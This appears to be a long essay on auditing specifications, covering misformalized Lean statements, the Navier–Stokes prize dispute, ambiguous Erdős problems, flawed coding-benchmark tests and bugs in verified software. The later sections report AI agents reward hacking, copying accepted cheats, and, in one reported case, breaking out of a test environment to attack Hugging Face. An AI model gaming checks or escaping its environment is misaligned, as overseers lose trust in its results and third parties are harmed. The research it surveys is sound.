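The lowest error rate comes from *PAPER2LEAN* (2026), in which Bai, Li and colleagues built an AI system that turns whole research papers into Lean and ran it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. Every resulting project compiled with complete proofs. Four experts in the field then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two experts per paper, and judged 473 of 494 faithful (95.7%). The counts for individual papers add up to 473 of 497, which barely changes the rate. Thirteen papers had no errors, while the worst had 18 faithful statements out of 24. Four papers account for 21 of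 the 24 failures in the individual counts, so the average is not a good predictor of the error rate for the next paper.

Some of the failures were serious. One paper includes the remark that a trajectory converges in a strong sense if a certain property holds. The Lean theorem assumed that property and concluded the same property, so its whole proof was `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged. The statement didn't mention the trajectory, yet the formalization system's own AI checker had approved it.

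In another case, the paper proves that a system's speed falls to zero faster than 1/t, where t is time. The Lean theorem assumed that the velocity tends to zero, along with several other facts that the paper derives along the way. The rules allowed the agents working on the proof to add assumptions to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it, if they decided that some were missing. This is a good reason to settle a milestone's statement before anyone starts on the proof, and to prevent anyone working on the proof from changing it.

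*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge et al., 2026) reports much worse results for textbooks. An AI judge compared Lean statements with the text in three AI-written projects. It judged that 42% of the statements differed from the text in the paper's own project on numerical analysis, 25% in M2F, on analysis, and 18% in RepoProver, on algebraic combinatorics. One theorem in the numerical analysis book holds for matrices of any size n, but the Lean version consists of seven separate theorems for n = 1 to 7, which are all true but don't prove the general theorem.

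Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts on the numerical analysis project. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten failures, so 42% is probably somewhat too high. The 25% is hard to interpret because nearly all the "textbook" statements in that project were descriptions that M2F itself had written.

Formal statements of competition problems aren't necessarily more accurate, even though the mathematics is easier. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand, found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable. Many others were too easy, often because the Lean statement supplied an answer that contestants had to find.

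### Why an average would be meaningless

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 variants of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified. Total findings equal 47% of the number of problems and certified findings equal 4%, but neither percentage is an error rate.

Most findings are warnings. For example, a checker flags a division if it can't prove that the divisor isn't zero, even though a person may see at once that the divisor is positive. Of 55 warnings labelled by hand, 13 were false alarms. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and ProverBench produced 370 findings from 325 problems. But these checkers can't detect when a formal statement leaves out half the question.

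A certified finding comes with evidence that a machine can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict one another. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench, like `trust_me` in the earlier example. Such an axiom makes the problem invalid as a test, but it doesn't mean that the claim is a bad translation.

The totals also include duplicates. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain identical statements, so their 74 findings appear twice. The totals also count a selection of 425 FormalMath problems separately from the full set. For this reason, Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the totals as error rates.

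Even for a single benchmark, the answer depends on the question. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited the proofs that the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had produced for miniF2F. All 438 passed a strict kernel-level check. The team also used a language model to score how well each Lean statement matched its English version. Here are four ways to measure what is wrong with miniF2F:

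| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean statements that needed correction by hand | Ospanov and colleagues | over 300 of 488 |
| Proved test statements with a poor match score | Yang and colleagues | 15.2% |
| Unprovable problems | Ospanov and colleagues | 16 of 488 |
| Certified findings | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 0 to 13, depending on the version |

Human judges also apply different standards. Bai and colleagues accepted a Lean statement that restored an assumption missing from the printed theorem, as long as the rest of the paper supported the assumption. *Fyan* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a formal statement must restate the text, differing at most by conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Rechecking 300 labelled statements against this rule changed 56 labels. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions of miniF2F rather than choose a single standard. For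 one, they rewrote the English to match the simpler Lean problem, for instance by including the answer. For the other, they restored the original competition question and changed the Lean to match. A Lean statement that supplies the answer can therefore be faithful in the first version but not in the second.

Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional vector space whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". They count this as a serious defect because they say the theorem needs that assumption. But given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, the result holds for every vector space, so the Lean statement is a true and more general theorem. Whether the omission is an error depends on whether you want the textbook's exercise or just a theorem that implies it.

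### Wrong statements can lower a score

Flawed statements can make AI provers look worse than they are, as well as better. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified flaws, corrected them by hand, and tested two provers on both versions. Both provers scored 0 out of 20 on the flawed versions because the statements were unprovable. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The flaws had lowered the scores, but not by much, since both provers still failed most of the corrected problems.

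Weak statements raise scores, and on miniF2F the effect was large. Ospanov and colleagues paired AI translators, which turn English problems into Lean, with AI provers. Lean accepted the best pair's proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but only 49.2% counted as solved when the team gave no credit for proving oversimplified problems. On the version with corrected English and matching Lean, Lean accepted the same pair's proofs for 74.2% of problems, and 69.7% counted as solved. For the provers alone, the corrections lowered accuracy on problems that had been too simple and raised it on those that had been unprovable.

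The effects of statements that are too strong and statements that are too weak can cancel in a total score, so a plausible total doesn't show that the individual problems are sound. They can't cancel when a milestone depends on a single theorem. If that theorem's statement is too strong, correct research fails, and if it is too weak, the result is a false pass.

### What separates the low rates from the high ones

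The need for new definitions seems to affect the rate of divergence most. Mathlib has very little numerical analysis, so the AI system in Meek and colleagues had to define many of the objects itself, and that project had the highest rate of the three. Mathlib covers RepoProver's subject well, and that project had the lowest rate. Meek and colleagues think that coverage plausibly explains the gap. Bai and colleagues started with a supporting library of about 48,000 lines on convex analysis and optimization, so their system could reuse many existing definitions. But none of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed. They used different AI systems, and Bai and colleagues relied on human experts where Meek and colleagues relied on an AI judge.

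How hard a theorem is to state also matters, and this is different from how hard it is to prove. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they formalized, 47 had a rating of 1 or 2, and none had a 4 or 5. The 11 mistakes therefore came from papers whose results were relatively easy to state. Many of the harder papers depend on subjects that Mathlib can barely express.

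Human review still leaves errors in formal statements. Browning and colleagues had already reviewed their statements when the AI audit found the 11 mistakes. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, yet at least 14% of the sample was unfaithful. Half of those errors were minor, however, and review may have removed many worse ones. Continued use seems to provide assurance that a single review doesn't. Nobody has found another misformalization in the *Annals* statements since their release in August 2026, and by 2 October people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. As with the classification of finite simple groups, these proofs show that the statements are provable, but not that they are as strong as intended.

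Open problems are the most attractive milestones and also the hardest to check this way, because there is no known proof to try. They also suffer from a selection effect. Suppose AI systems attempt 1,000 open problems, and 2% of the formal statements have a trivial shortcut, which is the upper figure from the random sample of other statements. If the systems find all 20 shortcuts and genuinely solve 10 problems, two thirds of the accepted proofs will be false passes. Something like this already happens to Firsching and colleagues, who regularly run AI provers over their collection and mostly find misformalizations when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs. They therefore inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand before accepting that the conjecture has been solved.

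## What if the specification is exact but the question was the wrong one?

OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations met the published terms of a $1 million prize. Two weeks after the announcement in September 2026, Scientific American published Howlett's article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* The article reported a complaint about the official English problem statement that the Clay Mathematics Institute had published in 2000, not about the Lean code.

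A specification audit therefore has to check both that the formal statement matches the written goal, which is called *fidelity*, and that the written goal is what people wanted to know. Most of the misformalizations in the previous section were failures of fidelity. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean statement matched the text and the text contained no mistake, but many mathematicians cared about a different question.

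### Four ways to win the prize

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an external force such as gravity. A second equation keeps the fluid from being compressed. The big question in three dimensions is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*.

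Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official description and asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Space | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution forever |
| B | Repeating, like wallpaper | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | A smooth force of the solver's choice | Some starting flow and force have no such solution |
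| D | Repeating | A smooth force of the solver's choice | The same |

There are also technical conditions. For instance, A and C require the fluid's energy to stay bounded. Fefferman offered four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

A and C could both be true. The opposite of A is that some flow breaks down with no force, while C also lets the solver pick a force, which makes it easier to prove. If A is false, C is true, because the solver can pick a force of zero, but proving C doesn't show that A is false. OpenAI proved C and D, which leaves A and B open.

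### What the force changes

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for any viscosity, there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1. The force acts only within a bounded region, and the fluid's energy stays bounded.

Blowup would be easy to produce if the force could be anything. You could take any incompressible flow, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over f, so the equation would hold by construction. But if the flow blows up, the leftover will normally blow up too, which amounts to pushing the fluid infinitely hard. It is hard to find a flow in which the terms of the equation go to infinity but cancel so well that the leftover stays smooth.

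OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. When a time τ remains, its radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its top speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy is roughly its volume times its speed squared:

τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

This goes to zero as τ does, so the speed becomes infinite in a region that holds almost no energy.

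The vortex alone would need an infinite external force to hold the flow together in a ring around it, where the forces don't balance. The construction adds rapid ripples in the ring. A tiny external force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the flow around it. Together the ripples redistribute momentum and cancel the infinite part of the required force. The external force no longer has to be infinite, but it does have to start an endless series of ever finer ripples in the right places.

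Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that the same flow could not blow up without a force. Their theorem covers any flow that, like OpenAI's, has a core perfectly symmetric about an axis and obeys certain limits on how fast the flow, averaged around that axis, can grow. It rules out blowup even if the force is *analytic*, which means that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A function that is merely smooth can be zero in one region and nonzero in another.

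If the force is analytic, the flow is also analytic at each moment before the supposed blowup. If the core is symmetric, the whole flow must then be symmetric, which rules out the ripples because they vary around the axis. Constantin and colleagues show that a symmetric flow within those growth limits stays regular. Uniform gravity is analytic, so it couldn't drive this kind of blowup.

The theorem shows that removing the force would take a construction substantially different from the existing one. It doesn't exclude a flow that grows at different rates, or one with strong ripples that reach into the core, so Howlett went too far in reporting that it shows OpenAI's method can never extend to the full problem.

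### Did OpenAI answer the question?

The published terms favour OpenAI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) restrict the prize to a complete solution of a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description", which includes C. Fefferman, who wrote the description, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Lei and Ren, who rewrote part of the proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) so that people could read it, consider it a major advance on the prize problem. There is also a physical argument for including a force. Diego Córdoba, who developed the forcing approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pointed out to Howlett that every known fluid is under some external force.

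Howlett writes that the AI found and exploited a loophole, but people had assigned it the forced versions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The announcement also states plainly that a force acts on the fluid.

Critics accept all of this and still think the important problem is open. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem for these equations is not. Most experts want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Fefferman gave Quanta a similar reason for studying fluids without walls. He said that a wall might be responsible for a singularity near it, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning seems to count against a force designed to cause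 blowup, though Fefferman was not talking about forces.

One could reply that such forces are not rare. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) shows that, under a weak enough measure of distance, every smooth force has a force arbitrarily close to it that causes blowup. I don't find this very reassuring, because the proof clears a small region of an ordinary flow and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup. It shows that one can hide the contrived force almost anywhere, but not that it would arise naturally.

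C is proved and A is open. The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics, but they dispute which statement should be called "the Navier–Stokes problem". The proof meets Clay's terms, but anyone who took the prize as a sign that we would know whether fluids can blow up without an external force should count it as a false pass.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not clearly taken a side. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, says the problem has "apparently been settled" and promises updates, but doesn't mention the force. The institute seems to have issued no ruling since. Its rules require a solution to be published in a suitable outlet, scrutinised for at least two more years and generally accepted by mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before September 2028. The institute alone decides whether a solution satisfactorily answers the questions in the official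 description, and it doesn't have to explain its decision. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### What an earlier audit could have found

Tao had done much of the audit fifteen years earlier in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* (2011). He wrote out the forced and unforced versions as separate conjectures and noted which answers would win the prize. He knew of only one case in which good behaviour without a force implied good behaviour with one, and it relied on a loophole in the official text.

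The loophole was in the repeating version, which required the velocity, but not the pressure, to repeat from one cell of space to the next. A pressure that doesn't repeat can accelerate the whole fluid, and Tao used this to remove the force's effect. Under that wording, proving D would have been as hard as disproving B, so D would have answered the unforced question. An erratum to Fefferman's description now requires the pressure to repeat as well. This is the sensible definition, but it made D easier to prove and took it further from what the critics wanted.

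So a careful reader could have seen that C might be true without settling A, but people had no reason to care. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that experts usually left the force out because they assumed it made no difference to blowup. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work gave them a reason to doubt this, and OpenAI's proof made the doubt a practical problem. Even so, an audit in 2000 could have included a quick question about each of the four statements: if somebody proved this one and nothing else, would you be satisfied?

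The institute anticipated something similar for other problems. If a counterexample refutes only a special case and the original problem survives in a reformulated version, the rules allow a small award instead of the full prize. They exclude Navier–Stokes and P versus NP because a resolution of either problem in either direction is a candidate for the full prize. That makes sense for P versus NP, where the two answers are opposites, but the Navier–Stokes answers are not, and the rules offer no smaller award for a proof of C that leaves A open.

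The overlap between the alternatives also caused trouble for people writing the problem in Lean, where the four were combined into one target, "A or B or C or D". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection separate from Formal Conjectures, includes a proof of this combined statement that uses no fluid dynamics. If A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, and rescaling that flow so that it works for every viscosity gives C. The maintainers removed the combined target in June 2026, but it came back in July and they removed it again in September. Kim Morrison had questioned another "existence or breakdown" statement of the problem in March 2025, in a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Auditors can catch this kind of mistake before anyone solves the problem, since finding it takes only logic.

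### Smaller problems, same difficulty

The problems that Paul Erdős left behind are often only a sentence or two long, and attempts to formalize them can show that the sentence was not precise enough. Problem 978 is about polynomials whose values avoid high powers of primes. One might ask, for example, whether a polynomial of degree four that doesn't factor takes infinitely many *squarefree* values, meaning values not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or the square of any other prime. As worded, the answer is no for a silly reason. The polynomial

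n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 4

doesn't factor, but the product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 24, so every value is divisible by 4. An exact statement has to exclude polynomials like this. Contributors refined the wording of problem 978 after people tried to formalize it, so in this case writing the specification was itself a useful audit.

The meaning of Problem 741 depends on which definition of "density" is used. The problem is whether a set of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive density can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. Density is roughly the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set, but that proportion may never settle on one value. For example, the share of numbers up to N whose first digit is 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as N grows, so this set has a *lower density* of 1/9, an *upper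 density* of 5/9, and no ordinary density. Switching from lower to upper density weakens both the assumption and the conclusion, so an answer to one version doesn't automatically answer the other. A formalizer has to choose between them, and a reader can spot that choice in advance, but neither can use Lean to check which density Erdős had in mind.

The gap in problem 124 drew attention only after the problem was solved. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. One such set is 3, 4 and 7, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, using each power of each number at most once. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean that the answer is yes, after the mathematician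 Boris Alexeev gave it the problem.

The version it proved counts 1 as a power of every base, which makes the proof very short. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. For each power x on this list, the earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than the sum of everything before it. This means you can make every whole number by adding powers from the list, using each entry at most once.

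Without the 1s, the sums fall short by a fixed amount and the argument fails. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős posed this harder version with Burr, Graham and Li in 1996, and Aristotle's proof didn't settle it.

Accounts of the episode differ on what the AI exploited. According to the problem's page on the Erdős problems website, the easier question comes from Erdős's later papers, which don't mention common factors and leave it unclear whether he meant to allow 1. If so, the crucial gap was already in the English, and a perfect translation into Lean would have kept it. Someone could have found the difference beforehand by comparing the later papers with the 1996 one, or by seriously trying to prove the easier version by hand. Alexeev concluded that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem, but not the one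 people had in mind.

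## Do passing tests, or a proof about code, show that software does what was asked?

Neither passing tests, even hidden ones, nor a proof is enough to show that software does what was asked. Until early 2026, AI developers commonly measured their models' programming ability with the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some correct changes also fail the tests. A proof covers inputs that no test tries, but it depends on a specification, which can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem statement. The proof also depends on assumptions about processors, networks and other software, which may be false.

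### How hidden tests judge a change

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a problem that a user reported and a developer fixed with a *pull request*, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the code. The benchmark gives an AI agent the user's report and the code from before the fix, then runs two sets of hidden tests on the agent's change. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if its change passes every test in both sets.

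The tests come from the developer's pull request and were written to check one particular fix. They can therefore be too weak and pass an incomplete fix, or too strict and fail a correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a test that is too strict. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. An agent could make the setting work and still fail, because the hidden test requires the function to warn users that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

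### Three audits of the tests

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged vague descriptions in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in all, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. With the best openly available setup, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new benchmark, up from 16% of the original.

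Both rating questions were about correct work failing. A developer who noticed that wrong work could pass could report this only in a free-text box. This made sense in 2024, when OpenAI was worried that the benchmark underestimated AI models, but it meant that the developers didn't search systematically for weak tests.

The second audit, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, covered 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed, although every one had survived the 2024 screening:

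- 35.5% had tests that demanded the details of one particular solution. For instance, the tests for a task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that uses another name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for work that the description didn't ask for. One pull request to the algebra library SymPy fixed three problems. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
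- 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all flawless. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. The audit also provides little evidence about weak tests, since those would be easiest to find among the tasks that o3 kept solving.

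A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer, where a good programmer new to the project would fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that mention it. GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, which must have been in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

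OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). This time the reviewers also looked for weak tests. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

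By then the leading score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all 105. The model probably also guessed or remembered requirements that the descriptions left out.

### What the maintainers would have merged

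METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared hidden tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, and only one of those had a fault in what the code did. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had code that was hard to read or maintain. These other problems were about as common in the changes that failed the hidden tests, so passing was little evidence that a change was free of them. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that the original developers took to do a task from scratch.

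For the larger study in 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. Most of the AI-written changes had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would then score 100%. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

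The maintainers' strictness doesn't seem to explain the gap, although they rejected a third of the code their own projects had accepted. METR also asked them how close each change was to something they would merge, and about 85% of the human-written changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR applied this 80% bar to the AI-written changes, it found much the same gap.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. Changes rejected for the first two reasons are false passes under any definition, because the hidden tests are there to catch those failures. The specification didn't cover code quality, so a badly written change is a false pass only if the goal was code that maintainers would accept. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than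 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

METR also looked for correct changes that the tests had rejected, and found them for 1 of the 27 issues it checked. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%, so this doesn't conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR stresses that its results don't show the limit of what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current models may well do better.

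### When the worker is rewarded for passing

A weak test does limited harm if the programmer is honestly trying to fix the problem, because a wrong fix passes only by luck. Suppose the tests accept one wrong program in every thousand. Somebody who submits a single wrong program has a 0.1% chance of a false pass. Somebody who tries 2,000 unrelated wrong programs and keeps whichever one passes has a chance of

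1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The tests are the same in both cases, and so is the flaw.

A programming contest in the summer of 2026 rewarded this kind of search. Entrants wrote code for graphics chips to do QR factorization, which splits a matrix into a product of two simpler ones. Entries had to pass a fixed set of accuracy checks, and the organisers ranked those that passed by speed. The winning entry was 107 times faster than the standard routine. A top-five entrant who was new to the subject reported running nearly 2,000 experiments with AI coding agents in fifteen days.

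Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, ran the top five entries on 1,050 further test cases. They made the inputs with the contest's own generator and judged the outputs with its own checker:

| Entry | Failures in the contest's 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 |
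| 3rd place | 0 | 327 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 |
| Standard routine | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five entries contained special code for the kinds of input that the contest scored. The written accuracy requirement was sound and the checker applied it correctly, but entrants could tune their programs to a fixed list of cases. Running the finalists on fresh inputs before announcing a winner would have exposed all five.

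AI developers run a similar contest whenever they train a model by rewarding it for passing automatic checks. The model can learn to pass the checks without doing the task, as the security company Gray Swan explains in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of how often AI agents do it, based on tests that the company funds itself.

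Cheating rates differ widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, the worst results were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that had 100 independent opportunities to cheat would do so at least once with a probability of about 55%. Cheating can also do much more damage than producing a wrong score. According to the same report, OpenAI agents that were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

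Cheating also spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

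Rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly all the cheats in the record were labelled as rejected, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

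These rates come mostly from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect of an accepted cheat appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents also cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds.

The faulty test in these experiments was too strict, like most of the flawed tests in OpenAI's 2026 audit. When the worker is honest, such a test can only deny credit to a correct program, not cause a false pass. But it can lead a worker that will cheat to get credit to produce the first false pass, which other agents then copy. Anyone who sets a milestone for AI agents therefore can't justify keeping an unfair test on the grounds that it is too strict rather than too lenient.

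### What a specification of a program contains

The contest entrants' approach of doing well on a fixed list wouldn't work with a proof. A program's specification has two main parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs that the program has to handle. The *postcondition* describes what must be true of the output. Either can be too weak or too strong:

| | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The program has to handle inputs that never occur, so a good program may fail | The proof leaves out inputs that do occur |
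| Postcondition | A wrong program can pass | A correct program can fail |

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested AI models on writing specifications for programming-contest problems and has examples from both rows. One problem asks for pairs of numbers that share no factor greater than 1. The model gpt5.3-codex wrote a postcondition that rules out only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it wrongly accepts 3 and 6. In another problem, the input is guaranteed to be a set of rectangles of which all but at most one have a point in common. Two models left this guarantee out of the precondition. The correct solution relies on it, so nobody could have proved that solution correct.

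The second mistake draws attention to itself because the proof fails. The first doesn't, which makes it more dangerous.

A proof also rests on assumptions about everything it doesn't cover, such as the processor, the operating system, the network and the tools that turn source code into a running program. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, depends on a formal description of each processor it supports. *DafnyCert* (2026) recounts that the description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction, although real instructions have only a fixed number of bits for it. The proof therefore held for an imaginary processor that accepted larger numbers than the real one does.

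### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network and have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or machines fail. The team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Many were serious, and some crashed servers or produced incorrect results.

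The bugs were where the verified parts met everything else. In a passage that Faria (2017) posted to a mailing list on system safety, Fonseca and colleagues place them in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the *shim layer*, which is the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. They found none in the protocols by which the computers coordinate, despite searching for more than eight months. Distributed protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong, so this is impressive evidence for the proofs.

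The specifications did less well. When a reply gets lost, a client normally sends its request again, and the server has to recognise the repeat or it might carry out the same bank transfer twice. According to *DafnyCert*, Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection with a small patch, and the altered program still verified. The specification had never required it. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* use the same question, whether a request takes effect at most once, to show how a specification can guarantee too little or too much.

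Another way to audit a specification is to break the program on purpose and run the proof again. If the broken version still verifies, the specification is missing something. *DafnyCert* cites a later project, IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs that each let an incorrect program pass. The bugs were in six verified systems written in Dafny, a language for programs with proofs.

### Specifications for AI-written code

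*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. One component was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The AI-written version packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof that the code would run without errors succeeded, and the code passed its tests at the smallest size. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. The paper concludes that a person's main duty in such a project is to check the specification against the published standard.

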